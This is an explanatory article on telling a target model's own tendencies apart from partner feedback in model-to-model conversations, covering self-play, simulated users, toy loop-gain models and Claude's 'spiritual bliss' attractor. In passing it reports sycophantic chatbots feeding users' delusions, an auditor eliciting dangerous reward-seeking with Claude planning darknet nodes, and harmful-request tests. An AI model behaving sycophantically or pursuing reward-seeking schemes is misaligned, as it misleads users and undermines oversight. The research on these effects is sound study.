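# Telling Model Effects from Feedback Effects in Conversations Between AI Models

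## How two models in conversation influence each other

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to write one side of a conversation, while a person usually writes the other. To study how an assistant behaves over a long conversation, researchers often have a second model write the person's side, which costs little and lets them run thousands of conversations overnight.

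In these studies, the target is the model whose behaviour the researchers want to describe, and the partner is the other speaker, either a model or a person. Researchers usually look for drift, a systematic change in some measured behaviour over the turns of the conversation. For example, the target might become more flattering or give up a position it first defended. The cause of drift is hard to identify because the partner has its own tendencies and also reacts to what the target writes. If the target becomes effusive, the cause may be the target, the partner, copying between the two, or a bug in the software that passes messages between them.

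### What each model reads

A chat model keeps no memory from one reply to the next. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless, which means a program must send the whole conversation so far with every request. Some services can store the conversation, which saves the developer some work but changes little else. OpenAI, for example, still bills all the earlier text as input at every turn.

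A model's context is everything it can refer to while it produces a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls it "working memory". The context begins with the system prompt, standing instructions in which a researcher can give the model a role, an opinion or a tone. The messages follow, labelled "user" and "assistant" in turn, and the model writes the next assistant message. A researcher can put anything under either label. Anthropic points out that earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model.

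To make two models talk, a researcher writes a small script that passes messages between them. Each model needs its own context, with its own messages under "assistant" and the other speaker's under "user". The script therefore has to swap the labels every time it switches models, which is easy to get wrong. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a framework for generating dialogues between a simulated client and a responder, stores each message with its speaker's name. It then relabels the messages as SELF and PARTNER from the point of view of whichever model goes next, without changing their wording or order.

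Ko and Geiping (2026) give a complete example in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. (An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that conversations from different starting points settle into and stay in.) They had two models discuss each of 20 contentious topics, such as tuition-free college. Both models were told in a system prompt that they were in an online discussion forum and should give well-reasoned opinions. For that topic, one model's prompt added the belief that free college would reduce student debt, and the other's added the belief that it would cost taxpayers billions. The conversation opened with a neutral request for thoughts that mentioned both views. The models then alternated for 20 turns, each rereading the conversation so far before it wrote. By the end, the two models had written nearly all the text in both contexts.

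### How researchers score the turns

Nobody wants to read thousands of these debates, so researchers score them automatically, mostly with two tools.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text. Texts with related content get lists that lie close together, so the distance between two lists measures how related the texts are, according to OpenAI's documentation. Ko and Geiping turn each reply into 384 numbers, which makes a conversation a path through a 384-dimensional space. They first subtract the average for each topic. Otherwise, the difference in subject alone would make a debate about zoos look far from one about corporate tax.

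Luo and Laban use embeddings to measure whether a model still holds to its assigned persona. They ask it a few fixed questions before the conversation starts, for instance what motivates it at this stage of life, and ask them again at turn t. If A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ the later one and E the embedding, then

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

The score is zero when the two lists point in the same direction, where the cosine is 1, and rises as the answers diverge. The researchers ask the questions in a separate call to the model to keep the answers out of the conversation.

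A distance measures how far a reply has moved, but not in what respect. Researchers use a judge model to assess that. A judge model is a language model that reads a reply or a whole transcript and returns a verdict. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists scores, choices between two texts and rankings among the forms a verdict can take. Ko and Geiping have a judge score every turn from 0 to 1 on traits such as agreement, flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. Judges are far cheaper than human raters but have biases of their own, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes both points. A judge that reads only finished transcripts cannot change what the two speakers wrote, but it can misread the transcripts. For example, a judge that grows more lenient as transcripts get longer would report drift where there was none.

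### Four common settings

Self-play is a conversation between two instances of the same model, while mixed-play is a conversation between two different models. Researchers use self-play as a natural baseline for how a model converses because no other model's habits affect the conversation. When Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts, it was also interested in "preferences that may exist independent from interactions with human users", according to its risk assessment, as quoted in the magazine Nautilus.

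A simulated user is a partner model instructed to write a human user's turns. Researchers use one because studies with people are costly, slow and hard to repeat, as Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) note in *SimulatorArena*. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) write the first user message by hand, and a user model continues for ten turns. They can instruct each side separately to favour a value, so that user and assistant favour the same value or opposing ones, such as personal autonomy and security. Simulated users are also routine outside academic papers. Every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been tested with Petri, an open-source set of tests in which, as Anthropic describes it, an "auditor" model simulates the scenario and a judge model scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour.

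In a debate, two models argue over a question, usually from opposite sides. Researchers who study influence like open-ended debates because the models can reframe the issue, change their stance or pick up each other's mannerisms.

An agent society is a larger group of models, often copies of one, that talk to one another over many rounds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes its appeal to social scientists as "a laboratory without recruitment costs". Setting one up takes little more than plain language. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to behave as a 35-year-old conservative from Texas and listing the things it can do, such as writing a post. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) run eight copies of one model for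 30 rounds, with four paired conversations of six turns in each round. In a group like that, a turn of phrase can spread through other agents between two that have never spoken to each other.

### The loop in symbols

All four settings rest on the same loop, and a little notation makes it easier to see where the trouble lies. What follows is a simplified version of the notation that Dou and colleagues use. Call the partner's message at turn t uₜ and the target's reply vₜ. The history after t turns is

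hₜ = (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂, …, uₜ, vₜ)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same history can yield different replies. Write P for the partner's probabilities and T for the target's, each with its own system prompt included. Then at every turn

uₜ ~ P( · | hₜ₋₁)

vₜ ~ T( · | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where "~" means "is a random draw from" and the bar means "given". If yₜ is the score of the target's reply at turn t, and the conversation has n turns, then drift is yₙ − y₁, the last score minus the first. Liscio and colleagues define it this way. The score in the last turn or turns is the endpoint.

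The target's first reply, v₁, becomes part of h₁. The partner reads h₁ before it writes u₂, and the target reads u₂ before it writes v₂. From the second turn on, the target is answering messages that its own earlier replies helped to produce. The two models form a closed loop in which each one's output becomes the other's input, so each can change the other.

Using the same partner model in every conversation does not keep the partner's messages the same. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a test in which every target faces the same simulated user, with the same prompts and settings. The simulated user still adapts its messages to each target's replies, so two targets can receive different messages as early as the second turn. Comparing the targets then means comparing conversations that differ in the user's messages as well as the targets' replies.

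### Five sources of drift

Suppose the target is a maths tutor, the partner is a simulated student, and the tutor's praise of the student, as rated by a judge model, rises steadily over 20 turns. This rise could have at least five causes. The examples are invented.

1. The target's own tendency: the tutor adds a little more praise at every turn whoever is on the other side, and would do so for a student who only ever typed "ok".
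2. The partner's tendency: the student model grows more and more grateful by habit, and the tutor is just answering thanks with compliments.
3. Mutual imitation: the tutor writes one stray "great question!", the student matches the tone and adds to it, the tutor matches that, and with a calmer partner neither would have gone anywhere.
4. Degeneration in a long context, meaning a loss of variety or coherence as a model conditions on more and more generated text: by turn 15 the tutor closes every reply with the same "you're doing wonderfully", whatever the student wrote.
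5. A fault of the setup: the script stops sending the system prompt after turn ten, and the instruction to go easy on the praise disappears with it.

Several of these can happen at once. If the target leans slightly towards praise and its partner amplifies that leaning, the two will drift more together than either would with a different partner.

Every conversation gets longer with each turn, so a plot of behaviour against turn number cannot by itself separate the effect of length from the other model's influence. Anthropic warns developers in *Context windows* that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect it calls "context rot". This happens whether the text came from a conversation or from documents.

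Setup faults are usually harder to see than the one in the invented example. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti et al. (2025) start with a seed sentence and run 25 turns in which each model responds to the other's output. They cap each response at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which can cut a reply off mid-sentence. The next model may then finish the sentence instead of answering it, which looks like agreement. Ko and Geiping evidently considered this, since their system prompt tells each model to give its own opinion if the other's message breaks off.

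### Why a transcript cannot settle the matter

Go back to the tutor. In each of the five cases the researcher could be holding the same 20 turns of text, word for word. The notation shows why. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of alternating factors:

P(u₁) × T(v₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | h₁) × T(v₂ | h₁, u₂) × …

A gushing transcript can be likely because the T factors favour gushing, because the P factors do, or because each set favours it only after the other model has started gushing, and the text alone can't distinguish these cases.

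Collecting more transcripts from the same pair of models helps somewhat. Each of the target's replies is a draw from T given a history that the researcher can read in full, so a large collection does contain information about the target, but only for histories that this pair produced. If the student was always grateful, the transcripts can't show whether the tutor would have flattered a curt student, however many there are. Endpoints are even less informative, because two quite different pairs can finish at the same one.

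Control engineers face a version of this problem. They often have to work out how a machine responds to its input from data recorded while an automatic controller was adjusting that input in response to the machine's output. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) describes how this feedback makes the input depend on the machine's own random disturbances. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) includes a small case in which the engineer can recover how quickly the process responds, but cannot separate the strength of its response from the strength of the controller's. The parallel with conversations is loose, because a conversation leaves a full written record and most machines don't. However, engineers traditionally remove the controller, feed in a known signal and observe the output, and that approach does carry over.

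When a model simulates a user, its partner's messages can influence what kind of person it simulates. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, imagine two health-coaching assistants, each talking to a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. The first coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the user model, filling in what the description leaves out, may start writing as a serious athlete. The second coach keeps things general and may get a less active man. If the second user reports more satisfaction, the second coach may be better, or that user may be easier to please. This could not happen in a trial with people, because a person's athletic past does not depend on which coach they meet, whereas the user model can fill in its user's past after the coach starts talking.

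Luo and Laban print a dialogue in which a model abandons its role, and rereading it does little to reveal why. The client model is assigned the role of a person who is overwhelmed by financial planning and needs help. In only its second message, it asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Some turns later it is offering emotional support, and the responder is thanking it. Abandoning an assigned role for the partner's is called echoing. Luo and Laban suggest three possible causes. The role labels in the client's context may have been misaligned, so that it took the adviser's messages for its own. The client may have reverted to its training as a helpful assistant. Or small slips by each model may have led to further slips by the other. Such feedback needs several turns to build up, so it explains the later messages better than the early budget question. The dialogue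 doesn't show whether the labels or the training is the better explanation. To find out, a researcher would have to correct the labels, run the conversation again and see whether the client still gives advice.

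## Deciding what the study is meant to show

Whether a result is an artifact, meaning an effect of the method and not of the model, depends on what the researcher uses it to claim. Suppose a researcher corrects the role labels in Luo and Laban's dialogue, runs it again and finds that the client no longer gives advice. The researcher would probably call the original result an artifact. But someone who had already built a training set with the faulty script would have a real problem, because the set would be full of clients giving budgeting tips.

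### Three kinds of claim

A reply claim is about how the target replies to a given history, and concerns only T, the target's probabilities. For the maths tutor, a reply claim might be that after ten polite thank-yous, the tutor's next message contains a compliment 60% of the time.

A loop claim describes how the target behaves in a closed loop with a stated kind of partner, so it concerns T and P together. For example, the claim might be that the tutor's praise rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over 20 turns with a simulated student instructed to be grateful.

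A claim about people concerns how the target will behave with human users. Real students replace the simulated one, and nobody can write down the probabilities of what they will say.

If the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 appears in all 500 runs and the script has no bugs, the loop claim is about as well supported as such a claim can be. The runs still don't prove that the tutor flatters children, because it may barely praise real students if they mostly type "ok, what about 3b?" If the tutor and the grateful student were instead two parts of one product and talked only to each other, the student's gratitude would belong in the measurement.

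In principle, a researcher who knew the reply probabilities of both the target and a partner for every possible history could work out how the target would behave with that partner. In practice there are far too many histories, so a reply claim covers only a sample of them, which someone has to choose.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* shows how much the three can differ. The researchers tested language models as medical advisers on exam-style questions, in conversation with people, and in conversation with simulated users, one in place of each person. The models did better on the exam questions than with people in 26 of 30 comparisons. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the results with people, so they were poor evidence of how well the models would advise patients, though good evidence of how well they answer exam questions. The models also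 did better with simulated users than with people, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly.

Randomly assigning conversations to conditions does not solve this problem either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of validity does and does not support. A sound causal comparison does not by itself justify conclusions about other populations, other tasks or other versions of the AI system.

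### Two pairs with the same endpoint

A toy model shows how two very different targets can end up looking the same. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let a be the target's warmth and b the partner's, where 0 is neutral and 1 is gushing. Each speaker has a tendency of its own, c, and adds a fraction, k, of the other speaker's warmth:

a = cA + kA·b

b = cB + kB·a

| | Pair one | Pair two |
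|---|---|---|
| Target's own tendency, cA | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Target's imitation, kA | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Partner's own tendency, cB | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partner's imitation, kB | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Level at which both speakers settle | 1 | 1 |
| Target's warmth with the partner fixed at 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both pairs have the same partner. The target in pair one is an imitator with little warmth of its own, while the target in pair two is warm with any partner. Both conversations settle at a = b = 1. If the researcher holds the partner at b = 0, the term kA·b disappears, leaving only the target's own tendency, which is 0.1 for the imitator and 0.9 for the warm target.

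To find where any such pair settles, substitute the second equation into the first:

a = cA + kA·(cB + kB·a)

a·(1 − kA·kB) = cA + kA·cB

a = (cA + kA·cB) / (1 − kA·kB)

Pair one gives (0.1 + 0.09) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.19 / 0.19 = 1. Pair two gives (0.9 + 0.01) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.91 / 0.91 = 1. Swapping the letters A and B gives the formula for b.

The product kA·kB is the loop gain. If something makes the target one unit warmer, the partner becomes kB units warmer in response, and the target then warms by another kA·kB units. Each further round multiplies the last addition by kA·kB, so the target's total increase is 1 + kA·kB + (kA·kB)² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − kA·kB) if the gain is below 1. In pair one the gain is 0.81, so the loop multiplies a small initial change by about 5.3. In pair two the gain is 0.09 and the multiplier is 1.1. At a gain of 1 or more the sum has no limit, and warmth would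 climb until it reached the top of the scale.

A high gain can turn a slight tendency into a dramatic endpoint. Ko and Geiping mention this amplification as a possible explanation for the "spiritual bliss" pattern, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 drift into mutual gratitude.

The toy model also shows how a true loop claim can mislead about people. Both the warm target and the imitator scored 1 with the simulated partner. Suppose that people have the same tendency as that partner but imitate an assistant much less, with kB = 0.2 instead of 0.9. The warm target then settles at 0.91 / 0.98, or about 0.93, which is close to its simulated score. The imitator settles at 0.19 / 0.82, or about 0.23, which is far below its own.

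### What a passive record leaves open

The difference between the two pairs is hardest to see at the endpoint and clearer in the early turns. If the partner opens with a message that scores 0, the imitator's replies in pair one score 0.10, 0.27, 0.41 and so on, while the warm target's first two replies in pair two score 0.90 and 0.99.

They help less if the researcher scores only the target. Exchanging the speakers in pair two makes the target the imitator and the partner the warm one, but the target's next score is still 0.91 plus 0.09 times its last score. Given the same first score, the target therefore produces the same series of scores whether it leads or follows.

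Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (*Drift No More?*, 2025) fitted a formula of this type to real models. They had language models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations, and measured at each turn how far a model's probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted the change in divergence as a function of its current level, and calculated the level at which it would stop changing. For Llama 3.1 8B, that level was 20.4 without reminders of the customer's goal and 17.6 with them. This is useful evidence for a loop claim about these customers and the reminders, but it doesn't show how much of either level comes from the agent at the other end of the conversation.

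Scoring both speakers isn't always enough. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, take up the control engineers' version of the problem, in which the controller often has to stay on for safety reasons. One of their examples carries over easily. Say that the target's next score is p times its own last score plus q times the partner's last score, plus some random noise. The partner always replies with exactly half the target's score. Consider three targets:

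- With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the expected next score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 times the last one.
- With p = 0.8 and q = 0, it is also 0.8 times the last one, though this target ignores its partner.
- With p = 0.4 and q = 0.8, it is 0.8 times the last one again, though this target leans heavily on its partner.

No amount of data from this loop can separate them. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that even knowing the partner's rule exactly doesn't help. They also show that with a fixed, noise-free controller of this kind, the engineer generally can't test afterwards whether the data were good enough using the data alone, so the engineer has to consider this before the experiment.

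*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), a study of language models, has much the same ambiguity. Agents received their own previous output along with their neighbours', and their texts became more alike, but each agent may simply have become more consistent with itself. The study had no condition in which agents saw only their own output, so the researchers treat their figure as an upper bound on social influence.

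The remedy is to add variation from outside the loop. Swapping the partner in the example for one that replies with a quarter of the target's score changes the three multipliers to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Gustavsson and colleagues show that switching between two suitably different controllers is enough for a process with one input and one output. An added signal also works if it keeps varying and is independent of the process. The engineer can leave the feedback in place, and the estimates can be at least as accurate as they would be without it, given the same variation in output.

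In a conversation, the outside variation can be a change in the partner's instructions, a message inserted at a turn the researcher chose in advance, or a replay of recorded partner turns. It must not depend on the target's replies. Inserting a curt message whenever the tutor gets too warm, for example, would create a second feedback loop.

Passive records can be useful. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković prove in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* that random noise alone can be enough to identify a process if the controller is sufficiently complex, the engineer's family of equations includes the true one, and there are enough data. Adding outside variation reaches the same accuracy sooner. A partner model is certainly complex, and it picks its words partly at random, which supplies some variation without any intervention. But nobody has a family of equations known to include a language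 model, so the proof can't be assumed to apply.

Scoring creates a further difficulty because the text is a complete record of the conversation, but a warmth score discards nearly all of it. The student may have mentioned an exam tomorrow, which made the tutor kinder and the student's later messages more emotional. In the scores, this looks like one speaker's warmth influencing the other's. Such correlations arise when feedback carries unmeasured disturbances around the loop. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, describe them as a central problem of the field.

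Sometimes researchers can get only a passive record. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. Provoking such episodes in an experiment would have been unethical, so the researchers analyzed the existing messages. They found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the person's later ones, beyond what the person's own earlier messages predicted. They call this necessary but not sufficient for showing influence, since something they did not measure could have influenced what both speakers said.

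### Where the toy model fails

The toy model is linear: doubling the partner's warmth doubles its effect. It therefore settles at the same point wherever the conversation starts, but real loops may have several settling points. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who begins undecided between a true and a false belief. When the chatbot always supports whatever the user last said, about half of the users become almost certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, depending on which opinion they happened to express first. The average belief across those conversations would not describe any of them. Nonlinearity also weakens the engineers' guarantees. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) presents a method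 in which an independent outside signal removes the bias due to feedback in linear systems but only reduces it in nonlinear ones.

Another problem is that the toy model leaves out memory. Each speaker reacts only to the other's latest message, so the model has no term for a speaker's influence on itself. A language model, however, rereads the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. In the chat logs, Mehta and colleagues estimated that the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four pathways on average, with a half-life of about 2.5 of its own messages. The person's influence on the chatbot was much stronger at first but had a half-life of less than half a message.

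Finally, a single k cannot describe how the target imitates, because behaviour has many dimensions. A partner's gratitude might make the target praise more, while the partner's vagueness makes the target less precise. A pair could also have a high loop gain for tone and almost none for opinion.

Researchers have nevertheless fitted richer versions of these equations to language models. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds. The researchers assigned the starting opinions, in every combination on a five-point scale, which is a form of outside variation. Their equation includes a pull towards the partner, much like k, and a pull towards the model's default opinion on the topic, which corresponds to c. The default opinion explained more than any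 other single factor in all six models. Both pulls generally faded within a few rounds, so even k was not constant.

The estimates also depend on which influences on opinion the equation includes. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a susceptibility to peers of 0.98 for Mistral Large and 0.82 for GPT-4o mini. In its equation, an agent can only follow its peers or stick to its initial opinion. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) adds a pull towards an opinion that all copies of a model share, which reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. For Llama 3.1, this left the neighbours with very little influence. The two studies used different models, so their numbers don't directly contradict each other. But if copies of a model agree because they share a default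 opinion, fitting an equation without that default will tend to overestimate peer influence.

A researcher can at least test a fitting method on a case with a known answer. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a set level of stubbornness and checked that the fitting method could recover it from the conversations.

### Questions to settle before the first run

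The study's claim should specify the target model, the kind of partner, the length of the conversation, and whether it is about replies, a feedback loop or people. For example, "The tutor becomes sycophantic" should be narrowed to "The tutor's praise rises by at least 0.3 over 20 turns with simulated students who write no thanks."

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Brockers and colleagues show how a test can fail to do this. They asked agents for their opinion on a statement and on its negation, such as that Bach is, or is not, a greater composer than Stravinsky. On some topics, agents running on one of the models, DolphinMixtral, leaned towards agreeing with both. If the agents had seen only one wording, a habit of saying yes would have looked like a shared opinion.

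The comparison should remove the suspected cause and as little else as possible. To test whether feedback matters, Chandra and colleagues compared their sycophantic chatbot with one that made random claims equally often, whatever the user had said. Random claims also led some users into false certainty, but the sycophantic chatbot did so more often at every rate they tested. If they had compared it only with an honest chatbot, they could not have separated the effect of feedback from the effect of falsehood.

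The researcher should also write down what result would refute the claim, with a number, and check that the planned conversations could produce it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) starts an evaluation with a similar check that the requested measurement is defined for the case. Suppose the claim is that the target in the toy model is warm by itself, and that a score below 0.5 with a neutral partner would refute it. If the researcher holds the partner at 0, the imitator scores 0.1 and the claim fails. If the researcher records only endpoints with the usual partner, both targets score 1, and no result could refute the claim.

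## Running a model against itself

Self-play is usually the first experiment a researcher runs, since it needs only one model and a short script. If 180 of 200 conversations between copies of a model end in the same way, the researcher has good support for a loop claim that, under this prompt, the model's conversations with itself tend to end that way. Even if the result is reproducible, it doesn't show what the model would do with any other partner.

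The toy model shows why. Both speakers now have the same tendency c and the same imitation k, so each settles where a = c + k·a, which gives

a = c / (1 − k)

An imitator with c = 0.1 and k = 0.9 and a warm model with c = 0.9 and k = 0.1 both settle at 1. In self-play, every change to the model changes both speakers, so the researcher can't change the partner and leave the target alone, as they could with two different models.

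This matters most when researchers compare versions of a model. Suppose an update lowers the imitator's k from 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves c unchanged. The imitator's self-play endpoint falls from 1 to 0.5, which looks like a change of personality, but with a partner held at 0, both versions score 0.1.

Self-play can't show which side causes the drift either. In any one conversation, one copy turns sentimental first and the other follows, but both are the same model. People are not copies of the model, so the endpoint of a self-play conversation is weak evidence of how the model will behave with them.

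### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the best-known case in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the new model. The researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence.

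The copies then moved from philosophy to profuse mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness. The copies often used Sanskrit, replied in emoji or sent blank messages. One sample transcript ends with the copies exchanging "Namaste", folded hands and stage directions for silence.

The 90–100% figure is for talk of consciousness and existence. Anthropic says only that "most" conversations turned to cosmic unity. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says that about 100% of the conversations progress to bliss, which is more than those figures show.

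Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji use varied much more. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations but averaged 15 per conversation across all 200, mostly because one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals. The average therefore doesn't represent a typical conversation.

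Claude also reached the bliss state in automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Claude began by planning a network of darknet nodes with "biometric kill switches" and finished with short lines about emptiness and a gateless gate. These tests are better evidence of a tendency in the target than the free conversations are, because the auditor had a job to do and wasn't just another copy with nothing to discuss. But the auditor was still reading and answering Claude's messages, so the conversation remained a closed loop.

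When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they typically stopped before the spiritual exploration, emoji or silence. Those later phases therefore depended partly on a script that kept prompting the copies for another message.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to interpret the transcripts. Its response expressed wonder and curiosity, and included the judgment that such interactions should continue. The response is another sample of how the model writes about itself, but it is poor evidence of what caused the warmth in the transcripts, because the same warmth may have shaped the response.

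### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several model generations in the same kind of experiment. The researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, varying the wording of an instruction that told the models they could act freely in an open-ended context. They analyzed the topics, the endings, and how long the copies kept up a substantive exchange before it turned into repetition or noise.

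Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The most common topic was the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%), what was performative about the exchange for Opus 4.6 (46%), and uncertainty about its own experience for Mythos Preview (50%). In a typical opening, Mythos Preview asks how the other AI feels and requests an answer that isn't rehearsed.

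The endings changed as well. Anthropic found the bliss pattern, which it describes here as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation or later. Sonnet 4.6's conversations with itself dwindled to exchanges of single emoji in 66% of cases, and Opus 4.6's did so in 57%. In 55% of Mythos Preview's, the copies stayed coherent but kept returning to their inability to end the conversation. In one, they wrote a sonnet together and then kept saying goodbye, each promising to let the other have the last word.

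Anthropic calls these endpoints "personalities", but it puts the word in quotation marks and says trained habits of style might be a better description. The toy model gives another reason for caution, since a modest change in imitation could make an endpoint disappear without changing how the model behaves with a neutral partner.

One of these results has support from outside self-play. Anthropic reports that in its ordinary chat interface, Mythos Preview also tends to wind conversations down, or to try for a final word, earlier than the user expects. Since the tendency also appears with human partners, who presumably don't share it, it probably belongs to the target.

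Three later Anthropic system cards list no section on self-interactions in their contents: one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), one for Claude Opus 5, and one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Seven models under one prompt

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran self-play with seven models from six developers. Each conversation had 60 messages and opened with "Hello!". Both copies received the same prompt, which described them as AI agents talking to another AI agent and included the line "There are no constraints on where this dialogue may lead."

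To find out which conversations reached bliss, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. It read each conversation through a sliding window of 14 messages and assigned one of six ordered phases, starting with initialization. The researchers counted the last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression", as the bliss attractor.

Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those phases before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases. So the pattern is not limited to Anthropic's models, but not every chat model shows it.

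The method can show whether a conversation followed Claude Opus 4's path, but not what happened if it didn't. It would presumably have to put a pair of models that settled into designing software in one of the early phases, along with a pair that never got past small talk. Ko and Geiping, who used embeddings instead of a fixed list of phases, found that self-play conversations settle into regions of embedding space specific to each model.

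The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also conflicts with Anthropic's, since Anthropic found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversation length is unlikely to be the reason, because Sonnet 4.5 reached that state in the first half. Different definitions are a more likely reason. Anthropic looked for capitals, infinity symbols and celebration, whereas a quiet exchange of single symbols could count as symbolic compression. The prompts also differed, and Sonnet 4.5 judged its own conversations, which is not ideal. Having a second judge model and a few people label a sample of the same transcripts under both definitions would resolve much of the conflict.

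Lopez-Sola and colleagues overstate their case when they suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt. Their evidence is that models reach the same region from different starting points, but three of the seven models had the same kind of dialogue and mostly didn't get there. The main conversations also all used one prompt, which could explain why the other four did.

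The researchers also placed finished conversations in the models' contexts and then sent harmful requests. The models responded safely more often than they did without a conversation, and the increase was larger after conversations that had reached bliss. But the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the others, so the researchers could not separate the effect of bliss from the effect of the model. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation that opened with an arithmetic problem also made harmful requests succeed less often.

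### Rival explanations

The best-known explanation is in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog post that compares the conversations to repeatedly copying a picture. When people had ChatGPT reproduce an image hundreds of times, each time from the last copy, whoever was in the original turned into a racial caricature. The post attributes this to a bias in the image generator that is almost invisible in a single copy. Likewise, Claude may have a slight bias towards spiritual talk, which grows turn after turn when two instances talk to each other.

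If that is right, the drift should be gradual. It should also weaken when a task or outside material holds the conversation to a subject, and conversations between models with other biases should end differently. The 13% rate in Anthropic's task-based tests is consistent with this, as are the different endings of later Claude models' conversations. But the bias could be too small to detect in any one reply. According to the post, a question about flatworm genetics gets an answer about flatworm genetics, with no detectable shift. Testing the explanation therefore requires a setup in which the bias can accumulate over many replies while the partner stays the same.

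Astral Codex Ten suggests that the bias is spiritual because Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the model filled in the rest of the character as "kind of a hippie". Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers, discuss the same idea in the interview *Claude Finds God* (2025). Bowman thinks that models learn during fine-tuning, the later stage of training, to take conversations in a warm and open-hearted direction, and that building on that 50 times produces "mantras and spiral emojis".

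This predicts that changing the character training alone would change the endpoint. The existing Claude versions can't test that because, as Bowman points out, they differ in their pretraining, their data and the weighting of their fine-tuning all at once. The Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen results count against a narrow version of the idea, limited to Anthropic's training, because Anthropic trained none of those models. The results are compatible with a broader version, because other developers also train friendly assistants. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also note that models share training texts and that some descend partly from other models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

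Perhaps the copies discuss consciousness because they know they are talking to an AI. In Anthropic's sample transcripts, both copies of Claude Opus 4 say so in their first messages. If this is the cause, the topic should come up less when a copy believes its partner is a person. A prompt that calls the partner human may not be enough to test this, because the copy may not believe it. Anthropic had Claude models compare real users' messages with a model's imitations of them, and found that more capable models were better at spotting the imitations. Knowing that the partner is an AI also explains the opening topic much better than it explains the gratitude and the silence.

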